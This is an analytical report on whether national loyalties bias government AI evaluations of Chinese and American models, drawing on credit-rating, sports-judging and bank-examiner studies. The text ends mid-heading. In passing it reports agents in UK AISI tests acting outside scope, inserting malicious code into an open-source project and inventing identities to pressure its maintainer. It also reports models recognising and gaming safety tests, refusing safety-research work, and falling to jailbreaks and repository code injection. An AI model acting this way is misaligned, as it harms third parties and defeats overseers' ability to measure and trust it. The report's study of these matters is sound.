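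CAISI checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a gross error, such as a faulty copy of the model, unlikely. But GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so the check provides little evidence about whether CAISI got V4 Pro's best performance on long tasks with tools, where two of the three big gaps appeared.

On those tasks, CAISI gave every model the same budget of weighted tokens. Output counts in full, new input counts at 23 per cent, and all input, including anything the model rereads, counts at another 2 per cent. A model that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 300,000 new ones and processes ten million input tokens in total therefore uses 469,000 of its budget. CAISI chose a common budget to make results comparable, but the same number of tokens can cost far more on one model than on another. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open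 Weight Models on Cyber?*, a simulated network attack of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus.

It is unclear whether CAISI's token limit lengthened the lag. UK AISI allowed five attempts at each short hacking task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and found V4 Pro comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens did not change which closed models matched the open ones. CAISI's lower limit could still have lowered the score of a model that needs many steps to reach an answer.

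A single figure in months also hides how the gap varies by capability. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in all three mathematics contests and on FrontierScience, but scored far below it in hacking, abstract reasoning and rewriting programs. Lambert (2026) had argued in April, in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, that treating the gap between open and closed models as one distance obscures which capabilities the models have.

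### Cost, and the one American model left

For the cost comparison, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This rule is reasonable for a buyer who wants to know whether any American model is as good and as cheap, but it hides how much more the leading American models cost. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which matched it on short hacking tasks, and found that Opus cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times V4 Pro's $0.28.

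DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, its cheapest capable rival, on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. CAISI said it left out two other benchmarks because its cost method could not yet handle PortBench's scoring and the GPT-5.4 mini run on ARC-AGI-2 had failed. In 2025 CAISI had told buyers that an American model was cheaper, but this time it listed the opposite result among its key findings. That result goes against CAISI's interest, because its parent department promotes American AI exports.

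### Kimi K3 and the unnamed American models

The starkest gap is in the joint report that UK AISI and CAISI published on July 23, 2026. Kimi K3 achieved no full exploits on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest models averaged 20. Luck cannot explain this gap, because a model with a 7 per cent chance on each task would fail all 41 only about one time in 20, and a model with an even chance, roughly the strongest models' rate, would almost never do so.

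The testers gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2 per cent, while the American models they compared it with averaged 76.2 per cent. The report did not name those models, as *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) noted, and the two institutes gave no reason. A general policy of secrecy is an unlikely explanation, because six days earlier CAISI had published scores on the same benchmark for three named American models: 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Opus 4.8.

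All three scores are far below 76.2, so the unnamed models were probably newer and stronger. A change in the test setup might explain a little of the difference, but GLM-5.2, which appears in both reports, gained only three points. The testers accurately called Kimi K3 "significantly below" the most recent frontier models. If they had used the named models for comparison, readers would have seen a Chinese model within nine points of GPT-5.5, which was three months old. That would have been more alarming, and more useful to defenders who want to know what attackers can soon download.

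The testers switched off the American models' outer filters, as in the GLM-5.2 capability tests, so the scores are weaker evidence of what a criminal could get from the public versions.

Shen wrote that the result challenged growing anxiety in Washington about Chinese open-source AI. Around the same time, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly at hacking, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking answers and would keep them out of any copied training data. This explanation fits the scores, but it depends on Kratsios's accusation, which is unproven.

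Later hacking scores may be even harder to interpret. Moonshot deliberately limited the ability of its upgraded Kimi model, launched in October, to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). A low score could therefore reflect that decision rather than a lag in Moonshot's technology.

### Outside estimates of the gap

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* criticized the eight-month figure most sharply. It said that CAISI probably has its own political agenda, and that CAISI showed a widening gap while an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant one. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, also read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap. At about the same time, in May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated a shorter lag. On its general index, the best open-weight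 models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from about three months in an estimate the previous October.

The estimates for hacking are closer together. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of open-weight models at six to seven months. In July, UK AISI estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

The most recent estimate, which concerns general ability, comes from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). It reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days but still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis' index.

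| Source | Date | Comparison | Kind of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American frontier | Five domains | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight with closed models | General index | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | All domains tested | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | Hacking | About 4 months |
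| UK AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight with closed models | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight with closed models | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| EconoTimes | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with a closed American model | General ability | 93 days |

These figures measure different things, so the spread between them doesn't measure anyone's bias. CAISI compares models by country, while Epoch AI and UK AISI compare open-weight models with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but some American models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, are also open-weight. The figures also have different dates, and a single strong release can shorten the lag by months.

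CAISI's eight-month estimate is nevertheless the longest lag in the table and twice Epoch AI's general estimate from the same month. CAISI's heavy weighting of abstract reasoning probably contributed. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract-reasoning benchmark among the nine in CAISI's table, so it may have counted as much as the three mathematics contests combined. In July, CAISI left that benchmark out and judged GLM-5.2 similar to an American model six months older. On hacking, it judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, as UK AISI did on its short tasks.

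### The missing political results

CAISI appears to have last published results on political content in its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking. Its 2026 reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include none. In an August letter to Lutnick, posted by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Representative Khanna complained about this and asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. He requested an answer by September 1.

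The V4 Pro report came out on May 1 without any political results, so the White House's reported halt to CAISI's publications in June cannot explain why CAISI stopped reporting them. CAISI may have stopped running the political tests, or run them without publishing the results. The Kimi K3 report is a special case because it covered only hacking.

Whatever the reason, the omission helped DeepSeek. Given V4 Pro's results on *InfoOps Bench*, a CAISI test would probably have produced another embarrassing headline.

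### Which suspicions the record supports

Little evidence supports the suspicion that CAISI invented or greatly inflated safeguard failures. Its most damaging results, from 2025, were on models that anyone could download and retest. The nonprofit SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 more harshly than CAISI did, finding that the model refused none of the hacking or biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI also saw no refusals when it asked GLM-5.2 to build exploits, but it reported that the model refused most openly malicious requests and that none of 31 public hijacking attacks ever succeeded against it. If incentives alone had shaped CAISI's reporting, it would have been less generous about the model's safeguards.

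There is more reason to suspect that CAISI understated what Chinese models can do. It understated Kimi K2 Thinking's gains, estimated a longer lag than outsiders did, and compared Kimi K3 with unnamed models, which made it look weaker than a comparison with the named models would have. Each of these has a plausible innocent explanation, and CAISI's close agreement with UK AISI on GLM-5.2 is evidence against a consistent bias. If there is a bias, it helps officials who want to boast of a US lead and hurts those who want to raise an alarm. It would not be hardening, because it makes a foreign model's risk look lower.

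The clearest distortion came from outside the tests. Lutnick used results on three models from one company to judge foreign AI in general, and the Action Plan had CAISI count Chinese government narratives but not US government ones. Neither required CAISI to change a score. Doubts about the scores themselves would be much easier to settle if CAISI named the American models in the Kimi K3 report and let an outside group run PortBench.

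## What Chinese and third-country testers have reported

If national bias explains CAISI's results, testers who answer to other governments should get different ones. Chinese testers have roughly the opposite interest to CAISI's, while British, European and other Asian testers have less at stake. Shanghai AI Laboratory provides the most useful check, since it runs Chinese and American models through the same tests and publishes each model's scores.

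### Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 report

In July 2025 the laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covers nine American models, eight Chinese ones and one from the French company Mistral. The Chinese models all came from DeepSeek and Alibaba, both based in Hangzhou, so no Shanghai company risked a bad result. The tests covered hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents.

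The laboratory sorted risks into three zones. Green means routine use is acceptable, yellow means a model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and red means the developer should stop. No model reached the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. None reached the yellow zone for hacking.

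That line was a score of 40 per cent on Cybench, the set of 40 hacking puzzles that CAISI also used. DeepSeek's R1-0528 had the highest score, 25 per cent, but it solved only one more puzzle than the best American models. The laboratory proposed the line after seeing the results, so it could set the line above every model's score. It also gave each model a single run of at most 30 messages, which probably kept scores down. CAISI reported much higher scores on the same puzzles two months later, partly because it tested newer models. The lenient line and short runs reduced the apparent hacking risk from American models as much as from Chinese ones.

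One test of safeguards used 600 prompts about infectious diseases that a responsible model should refuse. DeepSeek-V3 refused 12.8 per cent of them, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, refused 95.6 per cent. The laboratory singled out DeepSeek-V3 and two Alibaba models as particularly concerning. Publishing this went against the laboratory's interest, because it is backed by a Chinese city government and was criticising leading Chinese companies. The finding supports CAISI's most disputed claim, that DeepSeek's safeguards are much weaker than American ones.

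It also weakens Hartford's objection that CAISI's comparison was unfair because open-weight models generally have fewer safeguards. In the Shanghai tests, the four American open-weight models, all Llama, refused 57 per cent of the disease prompts on average, while the eight Chinese models, also open-weight, refused 25 per cent.

Testers in both countries evaluated R1-0528. In the Shanghai tests, the model refused about half of the disease prompts and 85 per cent of a set of more openly harmful biology questions. CAISI found that it complied with nearly all malicious requests under a common jailbreak. The two findings are compatible because jailbreaks are meant to defeat refusals.

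The laboratory's charts make the gap look smaller than its tables do. Its safety score for biological knowledge averages two refusal rates and two error rates on questions about dangerous biology, so a model that knows less gets a higher score. DeepSeek-V3 scores about 29 out of 100 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 53, a gap of 24 points, compared with 83 on the disease prompts alone. The formula is defensible because ignorance does make a model less dangerous, but a reader who looked only at the chart would underestimate how differently the two models treat a harmful request.

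### The 2026 update

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the laboratory's results in February with eight newer Chinese models and five newer American ones. Its main comparisons include six of the Chinese models and four of the American ones.

Two American models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.335) and GPT-5.2 (0.280), scored highest on PACEbench, a set of 32 simulated attack environments scored from 0 to 1. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-max, scored 0.190. Of the other two American models, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.161, behind three Chinese models, and Grok-4 scored 0.012, the lowest of the ten models tested. CAISI and UK AISI also found the strongest American models ahead at hacking, so the top two scores can be explained without tester bias, even though they would suit a tester who wanted to make American AI look dangerous.

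Carelessness may have affected these scores more than bias did. According to the text, no model got past an up-to-date firewall, but in the table Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 are listed as solving one of the three firewall challenges. If the text is right, each of those models would lose about 0.067 points, and GPT-5.2's lead over Qwen3-max would shrink from 0.09 to about 0.02.

Chinese models again did worse on safeguards. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues exposed AI agents to malicious code in a software repository and recorded how often the attack worked. Without any warning, it worked on every model more than 80 per cent of the time. When they added an explicit safety reminder to the instructions, the success rate fell to about 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but stayed at 60 per cent or more for all six Chinese models. The reminder made almost no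 difference to Moonshot's Kimi K2 or ByteDance's Seed-OSS. An American model, xAI's Grok-4, also did badly, with the attack still working 70 per cent of the time.

The table gives simple averages of the laboratory's published figures. It counts each model once, in reasoning mode if the laboratory tested that mode.

| Shanghai AI Laboratory's test | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
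| Disease prompts refused (2025) | 25% | 68% |
| Openly harmful biology questions refused (2025) | 56% | 86% |
| Malicious code attacks that worked despite a reminder (2026) | 75% | 24% |

Liu and colleagues did not point out this pattern. They concluded that safety reminders provide "only superficial protection". In the malicious code experiment, that was true of the Chinese models but not of Claude or Gemini. The conclusion also covered other experiments, including one in which the reminder did not help Claude at all, but its general wording still spared Chinese developers an embarrassing comparison. If the laboratory softens its findings, it does so in its summaries and not in its published tables.

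### Models and tests that the laboratory left out

Neither report lists Shanghai AI Laboratory's own Intern models among those tested. The newest, Intern-S1-Pro, came out too late for the 2026 update. The laboratory released it on February 4, four days after the cut-off, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). But its predecessor, Intern-S1, had been public since July 2025. Avoiding evaluating its own work would be a respectable reason for the laboratory to leave its models out, but readers learn about the weak safeguards of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot without learning whether the laboratory's own models share them.

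Two other omissions are harder to explain. DeepSeek, which had done badly in 2025, is missing from the main comparisons in 2026, although the researchers used its V3.2 model in a side experiment on AI agents' social behavior. The update also has no new results on biological and chemical risks, where Chinese models had refused few requests. The laboratory may have wanted to avoid drawing attention to that weakness, or it may have omitted the results for security reasons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that tests of chemical, biological and nuclear abilities involve sensitive information that could leak. The omission also meant there was no new test of American models' biological knowledge, on which several had scored high.

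The update includes one Shanghai company, MiniMax, which allows a rough test of local favoritism. Its model's results were mixed. It was among the least effective at manipulating a simulated vote, where ByteDance's Doubao was the most effective, but the malicious code attack worked on it 66 per cent of the time despite the reminder. One model is too few to show whether the laboratory favors companies from its own city.

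### CAICT and official warnings

CAICT, the research institute under China's industry ministry, has run a series of tests, AI Safety Benchmark, since 2024. The tests are mostly Chinese-language questions about forbidden content, data security and ethics, so a model could do well on them and still help a hacker. It would be most useful to know whether CAICT names domestic models that do badly, because naming only those that do well would protect weak domestic developers without changing any scores. There is too little public information to tell whether CAICT consistently names the poor performers.

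Language makes outside scrutiny harder. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six ways of governing AI but left out China because a fair assessment would have required reading regulations in Chinese. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes another set of tests, produced by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. If the institute and the Shanghai laboratory tested the same models, outsiders could compare two Chinese testers with ties to different cities.

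Official Chinese warnings about American AI products have come with much weaker evidence than Shanghai's reports. In the best-known case, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, over alleged backdoors in its H20 AI chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no test of an H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The lawmakers' proposals were real and gave China a reason to look for such features, but they were not evidence that the H20 already had them. By Kaufmann's standards this looks like threat inflation, because the regulator would probably not have accepted such weak evidence that the chip was safe.

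### A vulnerability database with two loyalties

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, runs CNNVD, a national database of software flaws, through a subordinate center. This is an older case of a state body that warns the public but also has a reason to keep quiet. Companies need to hear about a flaw quickly so they can fix it, but an intelligence service may want to use the flaw first.

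In 2017 the American security firm Recorded Future compared the publication dates of China's national vulnerability database, CNNVD, with those of its US counterpart. CNNVD was generally faster, taking 13 days on average compared with 33. But it was unusually slow with some dangerous flaws. It listed one in Microsoft Office almost two months after the American database did, and in the meantime the security firm Proofpoint reported that hackers it linked to China were exploiting the flaw. CNNVD also took about eight months longer than the American database to list two flaws in phone software from Adups, a Shanghai company whose software had sent users' text messages to servers in China.

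When Recorded Future checked again in early 2018, CNNVD had changed the publication dates of at least 267 of the 268 flaws the firm had flagged as suspiciously late, which erased the delays from the public record. Recorded Future had a stake in the story, since it sells threat intelligence and the CIA's venture fund had invested in it. But the changed dates match the firm's list almost exactly, which is hard to explain as an accident.

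These findings are eight years old and do not show how CNNVD behaves now. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. A 2023 Atlantic Council report, *Sleight of Hand*, found that the ministry's system shares these reports with other bodies, including one tied to the Ministry of State Security. Intelligence officers may therefore learn of a flaw before there is anything to publish, and have less need to delay a public listing.

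National bias explains only part of this case. The Adups delay protected a Chinese company, but the Microsoft delay hid a flaw in an American product, which is the opposite of overstating a rival's risks. A state evaluator with intelligence ties might likewise stay silent about a jailbreak in a rival's model because its own spies find it useful.

The United States has the same conflict. According to the Washington Post, the NSA used a Windows flaw for more than five years before it warned Microsoft in 2017. The NSA's director now decides which AI models count as covered frontier models. Outsiders caught CNNVD by comparing its dates with those a second database listed for the same flaws, but classified AI tests have no second public record to compare.

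### Britain and the American developers

UK AISI is the clearest recent example of a tester publishing bad news about a friendly country's companies. In its August 2026 disclosure about the agents that misbehaved in its hacking tests, it named the models. The institute reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in ten of the runs, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026). In the worst case, agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, according to *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026).

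On October 23 UK AISI followed up with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted the attack and draws broader lessons. This study is stronger evidence of independence than the first disclosure. The agents' actions had affected people outside the institute, so the incident might have become public anyway. Nothing similar forced UK AISI to publish a separate study of one company's model.

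UK AISI also had its own reputation to protect. According to Cyber Daily, its staff had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution, and this pushed the models toward more extreme methods. They had also assumed they did not need to tell the models to avoid manipulating people. A study of the model's faults could have distracted from these mistakes. But the institute admitted them publicly and changed its testing procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

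None of the developers that UK AISI criticized is a British national champion. Britain's closest equivalent is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. A similar account of misconduct by a Gemini model would be better evidence of how the institute treats a company that British ministers want to succeed.

The institute still depends on the companies it criticizes. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage AI safety research, and found no confirmed sabotage but frequent refusals to do the work. One of the four was an unreleased version of Claude that only Anthropic could supply, and Anthropic could respond to harsh findings by withholding the next such version. The US government could also interrupt access, as it did in June when its export controls forced Anthropic to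 take two models offline. No public evidence shows that either threat has changed a British finding, and the October account suggests that Anthropic's leverage has limits.

UK AISI concentrates on the most capable models and tests open-source ones "where relevant", according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The most capable models are mostly American, so the fact that AISI has published more flaws in American models than in Chinese ones is not a sign of bias against American companies. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, its hacking results were close to CAISI's. The two institutes wrote the report on Kimi K3 together, so it cannot serve as a second opinion.

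### The European Union and Asia

The EU may soon provide a more independent check. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). They are running the tests on secure infrastructure, according to *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026). *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* (Chang, 2026) reports that they want to learn what the models can and cannot do. No results appear to be public yet.

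The EU wants European developers such as Mistral to succeed, so it could gain from harsh findings about both American and Chinese models. It also gets American models late. Anthropic's most powerful model reached the EU after a three-month delay, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model on the day of its release, so European testers could publish more about Chinese models simply because they can get them sooner.

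South Korea's privacy regulator has investigated DeepSeek's app, but not the model's hacking ability or safeguards. In April 2025 it found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without the users' consent. The regulator does not criticize only Chinese companies, since it fined Google and Meta about 100 billion won in 2022. The DeepSeek finding applies to the online service, not to organizations that run the weights themselves, as CAISI did.

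Japan's and Singapore's AI safety institutes have taken part in the international network's joint tests, but the network designed those mainly to improve testing methods, not to judge models. Neither country has published many official results on the Chinese models that CAISI tested.

Neo Research, a private laboratory in Singapore, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai for evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost 80 per cent. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, which could distort every government's results. If American models recognized tests more often than Chinese models in 2025, the tests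 may have overstated American models' safety by more. That would have exaggerated the safeguard gap that CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory both found, even if neither tester was biased.

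## How large national bias is where it has been measured

CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory both tested DeepSeek's R1-0528, but they used different questions, so their results are not directly comparable. In several other fields, assessors with different loyalties have judged the same things in thousands of cases. Economists and political scientists have used these records to measure how much assessors favour their own countries.

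### The method

The researchers use the other assessors as a baseline. In each case, they subtract the others' average score from one assessor's score, which gives that assessor's gap. Then they compare the gaps for home and foreign subjects:

bias = average gap on home subjects − average gap on foreign subjects.

Subtracting the second term removes the effect of an assessor's general strictness or generosity. A skating judge who scores compatriots 0.2 points higher than the rest of the panel, and foreigners 0.1 points lower, has a bias of 0.3 points. This is the same quantity as national bias in AI testing, except that a high score is now favorable and the other assessors' scores are used in place of the true value.

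Comparing judges with one another is an imperfect substitute for checking them against the right answer. It misses any error that all the judges share, and it makes an accurate judge look biased when the rest are wrong.

### Credit ratings of governments

A sovereign credit rating is an opinion on how likely a government is to repay its debts. In *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings*, Fuchs and Gehring (2017) collected nine agencies' monthly ratings of 143 countries and territories from January 1990 to June 2013. Three of the agencies were American, two were Japanese, and the others were based in China, Canada, Germany and Cyprus. They converted the letter grades to a scale from 1 to 21, where 21 is AAA, and predicted each rating from about 20 facts about the country, such as its income, debt and past defaults. These facts alone explained 86 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

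On average, a credit rating agency rated its home country 0.95 points higher than a foreign country with the same characteristics, which is almost a full step, such as from AA to AA+. After the financial crisis worsened in September 2008, the home advantage was 1.7 points. In the strictest analysis, which compares different agencies' ratings of the same country in the same year, the home advantage was 0.70 points.

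Familiarity seems to explain the home advantage better than political pressure does. The advantage disappeared once Fuchs and Gehring controlled for how similar the languages of the agency's home country and the rated country were, because agencies also gave higher ratings to foreign countries with related languages. Better information probably doesn't explain the language effect, since having an office in the rated country did not reduce it. The German agency also gave higher ratings to countries whose people Germans trusted, according to polls. If AI testers have the same bias, protecting them from political pressure will not remove it.

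The gap between home and foreign agencies' ratings was much larger for China than for the United States. In June 2013 the Chinese agency Dagong gave China 21 points, while the other agencies gave it 18 on average. The three American agencies gave the United States an average of 20.7, and the others gave it 19.8. But the others included Dagong, which gave the United States only 16. Without Dagong, their average rises to at least 20.6, almost the same as the American agencies' average.

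That comparison makes the American agencies look unbiased, but Fitch and Moody's rated the United States more than a point higher than the way they rated other countries would predict. Agencies in allied countries may have been equally generous to the United States, or the prediction may have missed a real American strength, such as the dollar's role as the world's reserve currency.

Dagong's low rating of the United States is also ambiguous evidence of national bias. The agency had possible reasons for hostility, since its main shareholder was a former Chinese government official and American regulators had refused to recognize it in 2010. But it may have given debt more weight than other agencies did, whatever the country. Later events don't help much in judging whose rating was right, because even governments rated A seldom default.

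Credit rating agencies are private companies, but governments have some power over them. Standard & Poor's went against its own interest in 2011 by downgrading the United States. When the government later sued it for $5 billion, it said the lawsuit was retaliation. In 2012 American regulators brought a case against a smaller agency, Egan-Jones, two weeks after it downgraded the country. Neither case proves retaliation, but fear of retaliation gives an agency a reason to be lenient.

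### Judges in winter sports

Figure skating allows a cleaner comparison, because a panel of judges scores the same performance at the same time. The best-known study is *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (Zitzewitz 2006). Its skating data cover 2,976 performances at 16 events in the 2000–01 and 2001–02 seasons, according to a follow-up, *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz 2012). Judges scored skaters from their own country 0.45 standard deviations higher than the other judges did. The standard deviation here measures how much judges typically disagree about one performance, so the bias was nearly half the size of a typical disagreement.

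Skaters with a compatriot on the panel also got higher scores from the foreign judges, which suggests that judges were trading votes. Only 25 to 30 per cent of the total benefit came from the compatriot's own score.

Vote trading can mislead researchers who only compare judges with each other. Suppose a skater's compatriot adds one point and each of the other eight judges adds 0.3 in return for a favor in another event. The skater gains 3.4 points across the panel, but comparing the judges would show only that the compatriot scored the skater 0.7 points higher than the others did. Zitzewitz detected the other judges' favors by comparing the same skaters' scores with and without a compatriot on the panel. Agreement between allied AI testers would likewise be weaker evidence of fairness if they did each other favors, though there is no evidence that CAISI and UK AISI do.

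Ski jumpers also get higher scores from their compatriots, but they gain nothing overall because the other four judges mark them down very slightly, according to *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014). *Nationalistic bias among international experts* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2022) confirmed that judges favored their compatriots in competitions from 2010 to 2017. In a ski-jumping study summarized by Science Norway, judges from one country favored their own jumpers by 0.22 points, while the standard deviation of the scores for a single jump was 0.3. Judges from countries with more perceived corruption tended to show more bias, as Zitzewitz had also found in skating.

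The bias was still present at the 2026 Winter Olympics, where 30 of the 36 judges in the skating short programs favored their own country's skaters, according to an analysis carried by the regional broadcaster KFGO. If each judge had been equally likely to lean either way, a result that lopsided would happen about once in 29,000 tries. The average advantage was 1.93 points in the short programs and 3.34 in the long ones.

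Scores cannot show which judge was right. A Russian judge may overrate Russian skaters, or may correct for foreign judges who underrate them. Judges may also honestly prefer their own country's style. But Zitzewitz found that the bias was nearly as large on technical questions where national taste should matter little, such as whether a skater used the correct edge of the skate.

Skaters with a compatriot on the panel got no advantage on the parts of the score that officials set by formula, or on deductions for obvious faults such as falls. If the same is true of AI testing, bias is more likely when testers judge whether a reply is harmful than when they mark mathematics problems.

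### Favor toward one's own and hostility toward rivals

Most of these figures cannot show whether assessors are hostile to rivals. An assessor who favors compatriots and treats all foreigners alike will have the same measured bias as one who is fair to compatriots and harsh to foreigners. To separate the two, a researcher needs subjects from neutral countries:

favor = average gap on home subjects − average gap on neutral subjects

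hostility = average gap on neutral subjects − average gap on rival subjects.

If a judge scores compatriots 0.3 points above the panel, neutrals level with it and rivals 0.1 below, favor is 0.3 and hostility 0.1.

The best evidence that judges mark down rivals comes from the Cold War. Sala, Scott and Spriggs, three political scientists, studied about half a century of Olympic figure skating. During the Cold War, judges placed skaters from their own country about five places higher than other judges did, and also marked down skaters from the opposing military alliance, according to UC Davis' *Politics Bias Olympic Figure Skating Scores*. In the last few Winter Olympics before 2006, the researchers found little sign that judges still marked down the other side, though they still favored their own country's skaters. Hostility therefore seems to depend on a rivalry in a way that favoritism does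 not. The current rivalry between the United States and China is a reason to look for hostility in AI testing, but not evidence of it.

Results from after the Cold War are harder to interpret. In Zitzewitz's data from 2003 to 2009, skaters from an eastern group of countries got lower scores when more judges came from a western group. The eastern group included France as well as Russia, Ukraine and Poland, so it looks as much like a vote-trading group as a political alliance. The difference in scores could also have arisen because other judges overrated the eastern skaters.

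Credit ratings offer weak evidence that agencies penalize countries politically opposed to their own. Fuchs and Gehring measured political alignment by how often two countries voted the same way at the United Nations. The Chinese agency Dagong rated Malaysia, which often votes with China, about two points higher than the American agencies did. Across all nine agencies, however, countries that voted with an agency's home country did not reliably get better ratings. They got better ratings after September 2008, but the link was not reliable in the full data or under stricter controls.

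Researchers have studied favoritism toward one's own country more than hostility toward rivals. Braeunig (2025), in *National bias in international sports judging*, treats favoring compatriots and marking down their competitors as separate biases. One study in that review, by Heiniger and Mercier, covered six gymnastics disciplines and found that judges favored compatriots in four but marked down their compatriots' competitors in only two. Judges may have given those lower marks to help a compatriot win, without disliking the competitor's country.

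### State and federal bank examiners

Government bank examiners do work much closer to AI testing than skating judges do. Since the 1990s, US law has required state and federal supervisors to take turns examining many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends with a rating, called CAMELS, that covers the bank's capital, assets and management, among other things.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare federal and state examiners. Because the calendar decided who came next, federal examiners could not systematically arrive when a bank was in worse shape. The main analysis covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 of banks with less than $10 billion in assets and no serious problems, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. Federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as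 state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed the downgrades by upgrading more often. The difference was largest in the rating of a bank's management, which probably leaves the most room for discretion.

In *Inconsistent Regulators*, states whose examiners were more lenient than federal ones had higher rates of bank failure, and banks whose state and federal ratings differed more were more likely to get into severe trouble later. These links suggest that state examiners were too lenient rather than that federal ones were too harsh. But a weak local economy could produce both lenient ratings and failed banks, so the links do not prove that leniency caused the failures. The 2013 version of the paper stated that inconsistent supervision makes regulation less effective, while the published abstract says only that it "may" do so.

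Agarwal and colleagues found that concern for the local economy was a main reason for the leniency, and that local unemployment explained more of it than any other factor they examined. State supervisors also had less money and expertise. The study found no evidence that examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of being hired by them.

The result supports the argument that government AI testers might soften their findings about a national champion. Officials can go easy on companies that matter to their economy without taking bribes or planning to change jobs. But every bank in the study was American, so the study measures loyalty to a US state and provides no evidence about how officials treat foreign companies.

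### How regulators treat foreign companies

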